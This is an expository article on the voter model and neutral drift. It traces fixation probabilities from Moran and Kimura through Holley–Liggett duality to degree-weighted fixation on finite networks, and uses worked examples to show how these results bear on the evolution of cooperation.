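# The voter model on graphs: neutral drift and the fixation probability of a single invading strategy

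## Drift and fixation before the voter model

The voter model is a mathematical model of copying on a network. Each site holds a type, and from time to time a site replaces its type with that of a random neighbour, regardless of the merits of either. The name comes from treating the sites as voters and the types as opinions. Redner (2017), in *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks*, describes such a voter as having zero self-confidence. On a finite connected network, the copying continues until all sites agree, and much of the theory concerns which type takes over and how long that takes.

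Biologists and game theorists took up the voter model to study whether natural selection can spread cooperation, meaning behaviour that helps others but puts the individual performing it at a disadvantage. A rare behaviour sometimes takes over a small population by luck, so a single takeover is weak evidence of selection, and one has to know how often luck alone would produce it. The voter model gives that probability for a population on a network. For a single newcomer among N sites, it is 1/N when averaged over starting sites. Population geneticists had the same value for populations without a network before anyone studied the voter model.

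### Types, payoffs and the strength of selection

A population occupies N sites, with one individual at each. Every individual has one of two types, and a network determines which individuals are neighbours. A configuration specifies the type at every site. Fixation occurs when one type holds every site, after which nothing can change without new mutations. A type's fixation probability is its chance of reaching fixation from a given starting configuration.

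In evolutionary game theory a type is a strategy, a fixed way of playing a game with neighbours. The game here is nearly always the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a larger benefit b, and a defector does nothing. Two cooperators earn b − c each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator loses c and the defector gains b. A player earns c more by defecting, whatever its partner does, but two cooperators do better than two defectors.

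Payoffs matter for evolution only so far as they change who gets copied. Copying stands for inheritance where the sites are organisms, and for imitation where they are people. In 2004 Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, wrote an individual's fitness as

fitness = 1 − w + w × payoff,

where w, the selection strength, lies between 0 and 1. At w = 0 everybody has fitness 1 and the game has no effect. That is neutrality, and the change by chance that remains is neutral drift. "Weak selection" means that w is close to 0. Other authors write 1 + w × payoff, or the exponential of w × payoff, and often call the parameter β or δ. For small w these versions agree to first order.

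Most of the exact theory assumes weak selection. *Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2026) justifies this assumption on the ground that many things besides the game affect how well an individual does. An at least equally strong reason is mathematical. At general selection strengths, the computation grows exponentially with population size, whereas when the selection strength w is near 0, one can calculate a small correction to the neutral process. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) reports simulations on a 100 × 100 lattice with its opposite edges joined. At strength 0.01, the population looked like neutral drift and quickly reached fixation. At 0.1, it settled into a fluctuating mixture of cooperators and defectors, a behaviour that weak-selection results cannot be relied on to predict.

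It remains to say how copying happens, and two rules dominate the literature.

- Under death-birth updating a random site falls vacant, and its neighbours compete to fill it, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. At w = 0 all the neighbours have the same chance, and the rule is the voter model.
- Under birth-death updating one individual reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. At w = 0 every individual is equally likely to reproduce, and physicists call this neutral case the invasion process.

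On networks where some sites have more neighbours than others, the two rules give the same newcomer different chances, even at w = 0.

### One newcomer among ten

A well-mixed population is a complete graph, in which everyone is a neighbour of everyone else. The newcomers' positions do not matter, so their number n describes the population completely. The two update rules are also the same at w = 0, because under both, each step draws two different individuals at random and one takes on the type of the other.

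The number of newcomers, n, goes up by one if a resident copies a newcomer. The chance of drawing a resident as the copier is (N − n)/N, and the chance that it then copies a newcomer is n/(N − 1). The number goes down by one if a newcomer copies a resident, which has probability n/N times (N − n)/(N − 1). These two probabilities are equal, so n is as likely to rise as to fall. Otherwise it stays the same.

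So the expected value of n never moves. The population itself cannot stay mixed for ever, because from any mixed state there is some chance of an unbroken run of losses, and sooner or later n hits 0 or N. If P is the fixation probability of the newcomers, the expected value of n at the end is N × P + 0 × (1 − P). It must equal the n they started with, and therefore

P = n/N,

which is 1/N for a single newcomer. For N = 10 the numbers are these:

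| Newcomers n | Chance that n rises in one step | Chance that n falls in one step | Fixation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.278 | 0.278 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.9 |

One can check the top row by hand. Starting from one newcomer, the first change is equally likely to leave none or two. Two newcomers have a 2/10 chance of taking over, so one has half that chance, or 1/10. Half of all single newcomers disappear at the first change, and nine in ten disappear eventually. The middle columns affect only the speed. Changes are more frequent when the population is evenly split, but increases and decreases are always equally likely, so the speed doesn't affect either side's chance of winning.

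The same result follows from another argument that also applies to networks. If all ten individuals have different names and their offspring inherit them, one name eventually occupies every site. No individual is better placed than another, so each name has a 1/10 chance of taking over, and a type that starts with three of the ten names has a 3/10 chance. On an irregular network, a well-placed founder may have a better chance than a badly placed one. But exactly one name still takes over, so the ten chances add up to one and their average is still 1/10. Marrec, Lamberti and Bitbol (2020), in *Toward a universal model for spatially structured populations*, use this reasoning for networks whose nodes are whole colonies, and conclude that a neutral mutant starting at a random place has the same chance on every connected network. The chance for a founder at a particular site needs a separate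 formula, which came in 1983.

### Moran, Kimura and Maruyama

The statistician P. A. P. Moran introduced essentially the step-by-step process above in 1958, in *Random processes in genetics*. The earlier standard model, by Sewall Wright and R. A. Fisher, replaced the whole population at once in every generation. Moran let births and deaths happen one at a time, so that generations overlap. This made exact solutions possible, because the number of copies of a gene could change by at most one at each event, as in the gambler's ruin problem.

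The value 1/N predates the voter model. In *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population* (1962), Motoo Kimura refers to the neutral value as a known result and traces the quantitative treatment of chance in the fate of mutants to Fisher in 1922. In *Modeling Evolution Using the Probability of Fixation* (2014), McCandlish and Stoltzfus credit the early fixation formulas to J. B. S. Haldane, Fisher and Wright between 1927 and 1931, and an exact expression for Moran's process to Moran in 1959.

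What Kimura added was a general method. He treated a gene's share of the population as a continuous random path between 0 and 1, with a mean change M and a variance V per generation, both depending on the current share x. The fixation probability u, as a function of the share, then satisfies

(V/2) u″ + M u′ = 0, with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1.

For a neutral gene, M is zero, so u″ is zero and u is a straight line. A gene that starts with share p therefore takes over with probability p. A single newcomer starts with p = 1/N, so its probability is again 1/N. Kimura's formulas have 2N in place of N because he counted organisms that carry two copies of each gene. In the neutral case, the variance is x(1 − x)/N per generation. With time in units of N generations, the path is the Wright-Fisher diffusion, a random path on the interval from 0 to 1 with variance rate y(1 − y). Later work compares drift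 on large networks with this diffusion.

Kimura's solution also covers selection. If the gene has a small constant advantage s, and Ns is small too, the formula comes to approximately

u(p) = p + N s p(1 − p).

When selection is weak, the fixation probability is the neutral value plus a correction proportional to s. Among 100 copies, an advantage of s = 0.001 raises the chance that a single mutant fixes from 0.0100 to about 0.0110. Modern analyses of cooperation also add a correction to the neutral value, with w in place of s. Their correction is much more complicated because a cooperator's advantage depends on who its neighbours are.

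In 1970 Takeo Maruyama showed that, within limits, splitting a population into colonies that exchange migrants does not change the fixation probability. *Some invariant properties of a geographically structured finite population* (Maruyama, 1972) explains why. Migration moves individuals without changing how many there are of each type. Births and deaths change these totals only to the extent that colonies contain more than one type, because in a colony with one type left, any individual that dies is replaced by one of the same type. The degree of mixing within colonies therefore multiplies both the mean change M and the variance V, and it cancels out of Kimura's equation. Subdivision can still slow the process.

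His simulations bear this out. He followed neutral mutants in populations with 100 gene copies, where theory predicts fixation once in 100 trials:

- with ten colonies in a ring, each exchanging members with the colonies next to it, 62 of 7,000 mutants took over, after 843 generations on average;
- with ten colonies of varying size and migration from any one to any other, 71 of 6,972 took over, after 342 generations;
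- with random mating throughout, 200 of 20,936 took over, after 174 generations.

The three frequencies are 0.0089, 0.0102 and 0.0096, each within about one standard error of 0.01, while the times differ almost fivefold.

The result for selected genes requires that the total population stay constant, that migration not change the overall share of either type, and that a gene's effects add up, so that two copies give twice the advantage of one. It also fails if whole colonies die out. Barton (1993), in *The probability of fixation of a favoured allele in a subdivided population*, calculated that random extinctions add to the drift and lower an advantageous gene's chance of fixation. In the neutral case, extinctions may affect which founder's descendants take over, but one founder's line still does, so the average fixation probability over founders stays at 1/N.

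### Why 1/N is the yardstick

Nowak and his co-authors used the neutral fixation probability, which is 1/N in a population of N, to define when selection favours one strategy replacing another. Selection favours strategy A replacing strategy B if a single A takes over a population of B with probability greater than 1/N, and opposes the replacement if the probability is lower. Wang and Su use the same criterion for networks, with the newcomer at a random site.

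The word "favours" can mislead, because the definition sets a low bar. In a population of 10,000, a strategy with a fixation probability of 0.0002 has twice the neutral chance, yet it still dies out 9,998 times in 10,000. The criterion indicates the direction of selection but does not predict that the strategy will succeed on any one occasion.

The assumption of a single initial copy comes from mutation. If new types arise rarely, each has either vanished or taken over before the next appears. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* lists cases in which several cooperators may start together, for instance when they arrive as migrants or are deliberately placed in a social network. In a well-mixed population of size N, n cooperators have a fixation probability of n/N under neutral drift.

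Nowak and colleagues showed that the criterion can overturn a conclusion drawn from infinite populations. In their repeated game, players may cooperate or defect in every round. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, competes with a strategy that always defects. In an infinite population, tit-for-tat spreads only if its share already exceeds some threshold, so a lone tit-for-tat player dies out. In a finite population, chance can carry it over the threshold. For weak selection and a large population, selection favours tit-for-tat replacing the defectors if the threshold is below one third. With the payoffs they used (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 when one exploits the other), selection favours this replacement when pairs play more than 3 rounds on average in a large population, or more than 6.75 in a population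 of four.

The one-shot donation game has no such escape in a well-mixed population. A cooperator there pays c, and it also has one cooperator fewer among its possible partners than a defector has, since it cannot be its own partner. Its average payoff is lower by c + b/(N − 1), however many cooperators there are. Putting the donation game into their weak-selection formula gives a lone cooperator the fixation probability

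1/N − (w/2N) × [(N − 1)c + b],

which is below 1/N for every positive b and c. With N = 10, b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.01, the cooperator's chance is about 0.094, and that of a lone defector among nine cooperators is about 0.106. Raising b makes matters worse for the cooperator, because the benefits go to everyone but itself. For cooperation to pass 1/N in this game, cooperators must meet one another more often than they do in a well-mixed population. On a network they can, because copying between neighbours leaves like next to like.

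## The voter model and its backward random walks, 1973 to 1975

For neutral copying, one can calculate exactly how often neighbouring sites are of the same type. The method comes from two pairs of authors working on quite different subjects. In 1973 Peter Clifford and Aidan Sudbury published *A model for spatial conflict*, about two equally strong species fighting over territory. Each site belongs to one species, and sites change hands between neighbours. Holley and Liggett (1975), in *Ergodic Theorems for Weakly Interacting Infinite Systems and the Voter Model*, named the process the voter model and worked out its long-run behaviour in full. According to *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017), the two pairs arrived at the model independently.

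Holley and Liggett came from probability theory. In 1970, Frank Spitzer had started the study of interacting particle systems, which are large or infinite collections of sites whose random changes depend on one another. These systems are easy to define but usually very hard to solve. The voter model is an exception because questions about types can be restated as questions about random walks that run backwards in time. Durrett (2020), in *Tom Liggett's work on Interacting Particle Systems*, calls this correspondence, known as duality, the key to the analysis.

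### Copying rates

In the voter model, each site of a connected network has its own clock, which rings at random times, once per unit of time on average. When the clock rings, the site picks one of its neighbours with equal probability and copies that neighbour's type. A site therefore switches type at a rate equal to the fraction of its neighbours that hold the other type. For example, if three of a site's four neighbours hold the other type, it switches at rate 3/4.

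With N sites, the clocks ring N times on average per unit of time, so one unit corresponds to about N steps of Moran's process. In *Interacting Particle Systems on Random Graphs*, Capannoli and den Hollander (2024) define the model on any finite connected network and allow a site to copy some neighbours more often than others.

### The arrow diagram

On an infinite lattice, infinitely many clocks ring in any time interval, so there is no first ring from which to start computing. A diagram solves this problem. It came slightly later than Holley and Liggett's paper, which states its duality theorem in terms of probabilities. Harris (1978), in *Additive Set-Valued Markov Processes and Graphical Methods*, developed such diagrams for a wide class of processes, and Durrett (1981), in *An Introduction to Infinite Particle Systems*, builds the one for the voter model as follows.

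1. Draw a vertical line for each site, with time running upwards from 0.
2. On each line, mark the moments at which that site's clock rings.
3. At each mark, draw a horizontal arrow that ends there and starts on the line of the neighbour the site copies.

The starting types enter at the bottom of the diagram and flow upwards. Where an arrow ends, the type arriving along it replaces the type that was there. Durrett compares this to fluid in a system of pipes (the arrows) and dams (the marks). Some authors, including Cox and Durrett (2018) in *Evolutionary Games on the Torus with Weak Selection*, point the arrows the other way, from the copier to the site copied. The diagram doesn't depend on the types, so a single diagram gives the outcome for every starting configuration.

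In this example, five sites form a ring, so the neighbours of site 1 are sites 2 and 5. Site 1 starts with a newcomer of type A, and the other four sites start with type B. The clocks ring six times before time 2. The last column gives the number of the founding site whose type each site has inherited.

| Time | Event | Types at sites 1 to 5 | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | A B B B B | 1 2 3 4 5 |
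| 0.2 | 2 copies 1 | A A B B B | 1 1 3 4 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 copies 3 | A A B B B | 1 1 3 3 5 |
| 0.9 | 3 copies 2 | A A A B B | 1 1 1 3 5 |
| 1.3 | 5 copies 4 | A A A B B | 1 1 1 3 3 |
| 1.6 | 1 copies 5 | B A A B B | 3 1 1 3 3 |
| 1.8 | 4 copies 3 | B A A A B | 3 1 1 1 3 |

By time 2 the newcomer's type holds three sites and has lost the one where it began.

### Reading the diagram backwards

One can find the type at site 4 at time 2 without most of the table by following a path down from the top of line 4. At 1.8 an arrow enters site 4 from site 3, so the path moves to line 3. At 0.9 site 3 copied site 2, so the path moves to line 2, and at 0.2 site 2 copied site 1. The path reaches the bottom at site 1, which held A, so site 4 holds A at time 2. This path is the site's ancestral walk.

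Starting such a walk from every site gives the next table, which runs from the latest time to the earliest.

| Time | Move | Sites with a walk |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | start | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 1.8 | 4 to 3, merging | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| 1.6 | 1 to 5, merging | 2, 3, 5 |
| 1.3 | 5 to 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 0.9 | 3 to 2, merging | 2, 4 |
| 0.5 | 4 to 3 | 2, 3 |
| 0.2 | 2 to 1 | 1, 3 |

Two walks are left at time 0, at sites 1 and 3, the two founders in the last row of the forward table. The starting types of sites 2, 4 and 5 did not affect the outcome. If sites 1 and 3 had both started with A, the whole ring would hold A at time 2.

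Tracing the paths backward is useful because they follow a simple law. The random ring times have the same distribution whether time runs forwards or backwards, so a walk stays at its site for a random time, one unit on average, and then jumps to a random neighbour. Walks at different sites depend on different clocks, so they move independently. Once two walks reach the same site, they follow the same arrows and merge permanently. Probabilists call this system coalescing random walks.

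The type at a site at time t is therefore the starting type of the site its ancestral walk reaches after going back for time t. To find the joint distribution of types at three sites, even on an infinite lattice, one needs to follow only three walks. In the more general systems that Holley and Liggett considered, the backward paths can also branch, so their number can grow. They could solve the voter model completely largely because its backward paths can merge but not branch.

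On a finite network all the walks eventually merge, and every site then has the type of one founder. An exact formula for each founder's chance of taking over dates from 1983. Capannoli and den Hollander also use the walks to study how long this consensus takes. If every site starts with its own type, the consensus time has the same distribution as the time the walks from all sites take to merge into one. With only two types at the start, consensus takes no longer on average.

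### One and two dimensions

On the infinite lattice, the voter model's long-run behaviour depends on whether two backward walks are certain to meet. The difference between their positions is itself a random walk, which jumps at rate 2 because either walk may move, and they meet when it hits zero. George Pólya showed in 1921 that a walk that steps to a random nearest neighbour is certain to return to its starting point in one and two dimensions, but not in three or more (MathWorld, *Pólya's Random Walk Constants*).

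In one and two dimensions, any two ancestral walks eventually meet. Two sites can hold different types at time t only if their walks have not met within that time, and the probability of this falls to zero as t grows. This argument, which Durrett gives in *Stochastic Spatial Models*, proves that the voter model clusters. It works for any starting configuration and any number of types, and it extends from two sites to any finite set of sites.

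When Swart (2017), in *A Course in Interacting Particle Systems*, simulated a two-dimensional lattice with its edges joined, patches of a single type appeared early and kept growing. On the infinite lattice, the patches grow forever without reaching consensus, and each site changes type infinitely often as patch boundaries pass over it. If each site starts with A independently with probability u, a given site still holds A with probability u at any later time, because its backward walk ends at a site that started with A with that probability. Neither type therefore gains on average, even as neighbours come to agree.

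On an infinite lattice, by contrast, a single newcomer's type always dies out, in any dimension. Each link between an A and a B is as likely to turn the B into an A as the reverse, so the number of A's is as likely to rise as to fall, just as in Moran's process. The number has no upper limit at which it could stop, so it eventually reaches zero. This agrees with the fixation probability of 1/N, which approaches zero as N grows.

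### Three dimensions and more

In three or more dimensions, two walks may never meet, so disagreement can last. Holley and Liggett proved that if each site independently starts with A with probability u and B otherwise, the distribution of types converges to an equilibrium in which the density of A is still u. Here u is a density, not the fixation probability it denoted in Kimura's equation.

The sites in any finite set all hold B at time t if and only if all their ancestral walks end on sites that started with B. If the walks have merged into m distinct ones by then, this has probability (1 − u)^m. Since m can only fall and is at least 1, it eventually stops changing, and so the probability converges. These all-B probabilities determine the probabilities of all other configurations.

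Each density u between 0 and 1 has one such equilibrium. Capannoli and den Hollander find this remarkable because the model has no parameter to adjust; the lattice keeps the density it started with. At u = 0 and u = 1 the equilibria are the two states of full agreement. Holley and Liggett also showed that every other equilibrium is a mixture of these, obtained by drawing u at random and then drawing a configuration from the equilibrium with that density.

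This also happens when the starting types are not independent, provided that the starting distribution looks the same from every site and the share of A over large regions is certain to be u. It can fail without the second condition. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether the entire lattice starts with A or with B. Each site then has probability 1/2 of holding A, as in the equilibrium with u = 1/2, but no site ever changes type, so any two sites always agree.

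### How often neighbours disagree

The backward walks also give the correlations between sites, such as the probability that the origin holds A and another site x holds B at time t when the initial states are independent with density u.

If the two walks have met by time t, both sites have inherited the type of the same founder, so they agree and the event is impossible. If the walks have not met, they end on two different sites, whose starting types were independent. The walk from the origin ends on an A with probability u, and the other ends on a B with probability 1 − u. The meeting depends only on the arrows, and the starting types do not affect the arrows, so the probabilities multiply:

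P(origin A, x B at time t) = u(1 − u) × P(the walks have not met by time t).

Letting t grow gives the equilibrium value,

P(origin A, x B) = u(1 − u) p(0|x),

where p(0|x) is the chance that walks from the origin and from x never meet. The chance that the two sites disagree either way round is twice this.

For nearest neighbours in three dimensions, p(0|x) follows from Pólya's walk. A walk that leaves the origin is at a neighbouring site after one step, so its chance of ever coming back is the same as the chance that a walk from a neighbouring site ever hits the origin. MathWorld gives this as 0.3405. Two ancestral walks from neighbouring sites therefore meet with probability 0.34 and never meet with probability 0.66. Durrett (2014), in *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, reaches the never-meeting chance by another route, as one divided by the average number of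 times a walk visits its starting point, counting the start. That average is 1.516. (The paper prints it as 1.561, with two digits swapped, and so arrives at 0.640 where the value should be 0.659.)

| Density u of A | Neighbours disagree, independent sites | Neighbours disagree, voter equilibrium | Chance that an A's neighbour is an A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.330 | 0.670 |
| 0.1 | 0.180 | 0.119 | 0.406 |
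| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.347 |

The last column matters most for cooperation. In a well-mixed population, individuals of a type that makes up 1 per cent of the population meet their own type about 1 per cent of the time. In the voter equilibrium they do so about 35 per cent of the time, and the figure stays above 34 per cent however rare the type becomes. This happens because neighbours often have a recent common ancestor, even though individuals don't choose their neighbours and neither type has an advantage.

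These correlations extend over long distances. Durrett's 1981 survey reports a result of Maury Bramson and David Griffeath on the number of A's in a cube of side n in the three-dimensional equilibrium. The fluctuations in this number grow like n^(5/2), compared with n^(3/2) if the sites were independent. Making the side four times as long therefore only halves the fluctuations in the share of A's, whereas with independent sites it would cut them to an eighth.

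Two neighbours of the same site are also related, and these are the individuals that compete when the site falls vacant. In *Voter Model Perturbations and Reaction Diffusion Equations* (2011), Cox, Durrett and Perkins prove that the walks of two neighbours of a site, drawn independently at random, have the same chance of never meeting as the walks of a site and its neighbour, 0.66 in the cubic case. The difference between the walks of a site and its neighbour starts one step from zero. Its first jump gives it the same distribution as the difference between two random neighbours, and it cannot reach zero before that jump. One draw in six picks the same neighbour twice, and such a pair has already met, so two different neighbours have a higher chance of never meeting, 0.79.

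### Three sites

With three sites there are more cases, but the reasoning is the same. Let the origin hold A and both x and y hold B. The walk from the origin must avoid the other two for ever, since a meeting would force agreement. The walks from x and y may or may not merge with each other. If they never do, three separate founders have to hold the right types, which has probability u(1 − u)². If they merge, two founders suffice, with probability u(1 − u). Hence

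P(origin A, x B, y B) = p(0|x|y) u(1 − u)² + p(0|x,y) u(1 − u),

where p(0|x|y) is the chance that no two of the three walks ever meet, and p(0|x,y) the chance that those from x and y merge while the one from the origin stays clear of both. One can work out the probabilities for four or more sites in the same way, with a longer list of cases each time.

No simple formula gives the three-walk probabilities, but they can be estimated by simulation. Let x be a random neighbour of the origin and y a random neighbour of x, so that y is the origin itself one time in six. Durrett's 2014 paper reports simulations by Yuan Zhang in which the three walks stay apart for ever with probability between 0.32 and 0.33 on the cubic lattice. The other term can be calculated from this result, because each of the three pairs has the same chance, 0.66, of never meeting. The three ways in which exactly one pair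 merges are therefore equally likely, each with probability about 0.17. At u = 1/2 the formula then gives 0.325/8 + 0.167/4, or about 0.082. If the types were independent, the result would be 0.104, allowing for the cases where y is the origin.

Once payoffs affect copying, chains of a site, its neighbour and the neighbour's neighbour become relevant, because whether the site copies its neighbour depends on what that neighbour earns from its own neighbours. The analyses of weak selection on large lattices from 2013 to 2018 use the equilibrium probabilities for these chains as inputs.

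## The exact fixation probability on a finite network, 1983

A single newcomer's type always dies out on an infinite lattice, but it can take over a finite connected network. The ancestral walks determine the probability of this exactly. All the walks eventually merge, so every site ends up with the type of one founder. A type's fixation probability is the probability that this founder had it.

Let π(x) be the share of its time that a single random walk spends at site x in the long run. These shares form the walk's stationary distribution. If a type starts on a set of sites A, and the other type holds all the remaining sites, then

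P(fixation from A) = the sum of π(x) over the sites x in A.

On an undirected graph, where any two neighbours can copy each other, π(x) is the degree of x (its number of neighbours) divided by the sum of all degrees. A type that starts on sites with a quarter of the total degree therefore has a one in four chance of taking over the network. Later work on cooperation calls π(x) the reproductive value of site x.

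Donnelly and Welsh (1983), in *Finite particle systems and infection models*, studied how the voter model behaves before it settles on finite structures rather than infinite lattices. Berenbrink, Giakkoupis and colleagues (2016), in *Bounds on the Voter Model in Dynamic Networks*, credit them with showing that, on any graph where one site updates at a time, a type's chance of prevailing is proportional to the total degree of its starting sites. Later papers relaxed the assumptions. Nakata, Imahayashi and Yamashita (2000) determined when agreement is certain, and the chance of each outcome, on weighted directed graphs, where copying can go one way only. Hassin and Peleg (2001), in *Distributed probabilistic polling and applications to proportionate agreement*, let all sites copy at the same time, as a simple way for computers in a network to agree on a value. Chen, Choi and Cox (2013), in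 *On the Convergence of Densities of Finite Voter Models*, allow any copying rates under which every site can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries.

### The weighted share is a fair game

In Moran's process, the number of newcomers is as likely to rise as to fall. This is no longer true when sites have different numbers of neighbours. Suppose site x has two neighbours, one of which, y, has only x as a neighbour. Then y copies x every time its clock rings, but x copies y only half the times its own clock rings, so types pass from x to y twice as fast as from y to x.

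Weighting each site by its degree corrects for this. On an edge between a site x that holds A and a site y that holds B, y copies x at rate 1/deg(y), and this adds deg(y) to the total degree of the A sites. Likewise, x copies y at rate 1/deg(x), and this subtracts deg(x). The expected gain and the expected loss are both 1 per unit of time, so they cancel. The same happens on every edge between unlike sites, and edges between like sites have no effect.

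Let M be the total degree of the A sites divided by the sum of all degrees. Its expected value never changes, which makes it a martingale, or fair game. As in Moran's process, one type eventually takes over, so M ends at 1 if A takes over and at 0 if A dies out. The fixation probability therefore equals the initial value of M.

Chen (2013), in *Sharp Benefit-to-Cost Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation on Regular Graphs*, gives this proof and also shows that every function of the configuration whose expected value stays constant has the form a + bM, where a and b are constants.

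The argument also covers one-way copying and unequal copying rates. Let r(x,y) be the rate at which x copies y, and give each site x the weight π(x). The expected change in the total weight of the A sites is zero in every configuration if, for each site y,

the sum over x of π(x) r(x,y) = π(y) × (the total rate at which y copies others).

The left side is the rate at which y's type gains weight when other sites copy y, and the right side is the rate at which it loses weight when y copies others. The same equation defines the stationary distribution of a walk that jumps from x to y at rate r(x,y), because it sets the flow of walkers into y equal to the flow out.

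For example, let site 1 copy site 2 at rate 2, and let site 2 copy site 1 at rate 1. After the first copy, both sites have the same type, which is site 2's original type with probability 2/3. A site that copies more often has less influence on the outcome.

### The position of the last common ancestor

In the backward proof, the ancestors of the strategy at any site x form a random walk. The probability that x holds A at time t therefore equals the probability that a random walk from x is on one of the initial A sites after time t. On a finite connected network, the walk's starting point matters less and less over time, and this probability approaches the sum of π over the initial A sites.

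By then the walks from all the sites have almost certainly merged, so every site has the same type as x. The probability that A occupies the whole network therefore has the same limit. In *Random walks and diffusion on networks*, Masuda, Porter and Lambiotte (2016) derive the result this way for directed networks, where the ancestral walk moves from a site to one that it copies.

Shakarian, Roos and Moores (2013), in *A Novel Analytical Method for Evolutionary Graph Theory Problems*, follow the approach to the limit numerically by calculating the probability that each site holds the newcomer's type after each step. When one random site updates per step, a site's new probability is (1 − 1/N) times its old one plus 1/N times the average over the sites it can copy. Because each new value is an average of old ones, the fixation probability always lies between the smallest and largest current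 values. In their experiments, the method was several orders of magnitude faster than repeated simulation.

### Four sites in a row

Let sites 1, 2, 3 and 4 form a path. Their degrees are 1, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to 6.

| Newcomers start at | Share of sites | Total degree | Fixation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1/2 |
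| 1 and 3 | 1/2 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 4 | 2/3 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3/4 | 5 | 5/6 |

The top row is easy to check without the formula. A lone newcomer at site 1 disappears if site 1 copies site 2, which happens at rate 1, and spreads if site 2 copies site 1, which happens at rate 1/2. The probability that it spreads before disappearing is therefore 1/3. If it spreads, newcomers hold one half of the path and residents the other, so by symmetry each side has an even chance of taking over. The fixation probability is 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6.

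For a newcomer at site 2, the method of Shakarian and colleagues starts from the probabilities 0, 1, 0 and 0. After 20 steps, the probabilities at the four sites are 0.356, 0.345, 0.322 and 0.310, so the fixation probability lies between 0.310 and 0.356, a narrow range around 1/3.

### Initial proportions and positions

The probabilities in the table add across starting sites. A newcomer at site 1 takes over with probability 1/6 and one at site 2 with probability 1/3, so newcomers at both take over with probability 1/2. This holds on any network because, as in the argument from named founders, two founders cannot both take over. Shakarian and colleagues prove the same for directed and weighted graphs, extending a proof by Mark Broom and co-authors for undirected, unweighted ones.

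In general, each of the 2^N − 2 mixed configurations (more than a million for 20 sites) has its own fixation probability. In the voter model, additivity means that the N values of π determine them all.

Additivity also means that clustering does not affect the fixation probability of neutral types. Two newcomers at sites 1 and 2, which are neighbours, have the same fixation probability, 1/2, as two at sites 1 and 3, which are not. The arrangement matters once payoffs affect copying.

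On a k-regular graph, where every site has k neighbours, π is 1/N at every site. Hence n newcomers fixate with probability n/N, whether they start in a compact block or scattered over the network. The torus, a finite lattice whose opposite edges are joined, is one such graph.

On an irregular graph, a newcomer's fixation probability depends on its site, but the average over all sites is still exactly 1/N because the values of π add up to 1. Likewise, n newcomers on randomly chosen sites have fixation probability n/N. In the table, the six possible pairs include two more with probability 1/2 (sites 2 and 4, and sites 3 and 4), and the average over all six is 1/2.

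For a particular starting configuration, however, the fixation probability depends on which sites the newcomers hold, not just how many. Abdullah and Draief (2012), in *Global Majority Consensus by Local Majority Polling on Graphs of a Given Degree Sequence*, point out that a minority on high-degree sites has a better chance than its share of the population. In a complete bipartite graph, for example, the sites form two groups, and each site is linked to every site in the other group. Sood and Redner, in *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs*, show that the sum of the newcomers' shares in the two groups is constant on average, so the fixation probability is the mean of the two shares. With groups of 2 and 8 sites, newcomers who hold the whole small group make up 20 per cent of the population but take over with probability one half. A star, with one hub and many outer sites, is the extreme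 case, because the hub alone has half the total degree.

### One-way influence

On a directed network, the formula requires that every site can influence every other through some chain of copying. Suppose site 1 copies only site 2, site 2 copies only site 3, and site 3 copies site 1 or site 2 with equal probability. Every site can then influence every other, and the balance equation gives π as 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5. As a first approximation to a site's influence, Masuda and colleagues use the number of sites that can copy it. These numbers are 1, 2 and 1 here, so the approximation gives 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. This underestimates the influence of site 3, because its only copier, site 2, is itself influential.

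If site 1 never copies another site but every other site can still inherit from it, all ancestral walks end at site 1 and stay there. Its type takes over with probability 1, and a newcomer at any other site cannot fix. The formula still holds with π equal to 1 at site 1 and 0 elsewhere, and the average fixation probability over starting sites is still 1/N.

The formula fails when there are two such sites. Suppose sites 1 and 3 copy nobody and site 2 copies either of them. If sites 1 and 3 hold different types, site 2 keeps switching forever. A walk that reaches site 1 never meets one that reaches site 3, so there is no single last ancestor. A lone newcomer therefore has fixation probability 0 from every starting site, and the average is 0 instead of 1/3. A lone newcomer also cannot fix in any other network with two or more groups whose members never copy outsiders.

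### Simultaneous copying and changing networks

If all sites copy at the same moment, the weighted share M is still constant on average, but the process may never reach fixation. For example, on a bipartite graph, where every edge joins one side to the other, the sides swap types at every step if one holds only A and the other only B.

The path of four sites is bipartite, with sites 1 and 3 on one side and sites 2 and 4 on the other. Walks that start on opposite sides stay on opposite sides, so they never meet and are independent. A type takes over only if both sides trace their ancestry to sites that initially held it, so its probability of taking over is the product of its degree-weighted shares on the two sides. Newcomers at sites 2 and 3 have a share of 2/3 on each side, so they take over with probability 4/9, not 2/3. The residents win with probability 1/9, and the two types swap sides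 forever with probability 4/9. A single newcomer has a share of 0 on one side and can never take over.

According to the survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), Hassin and Peleg showed that simultaneous copying reaches consensus on every connected graph that is not bipartite. For bipartite graphs, Berenbrink and colleagues let each site copy with probability 1/2 and otherwise keep its type. Walks from opposite sides can then meet, and the original formula holds again.

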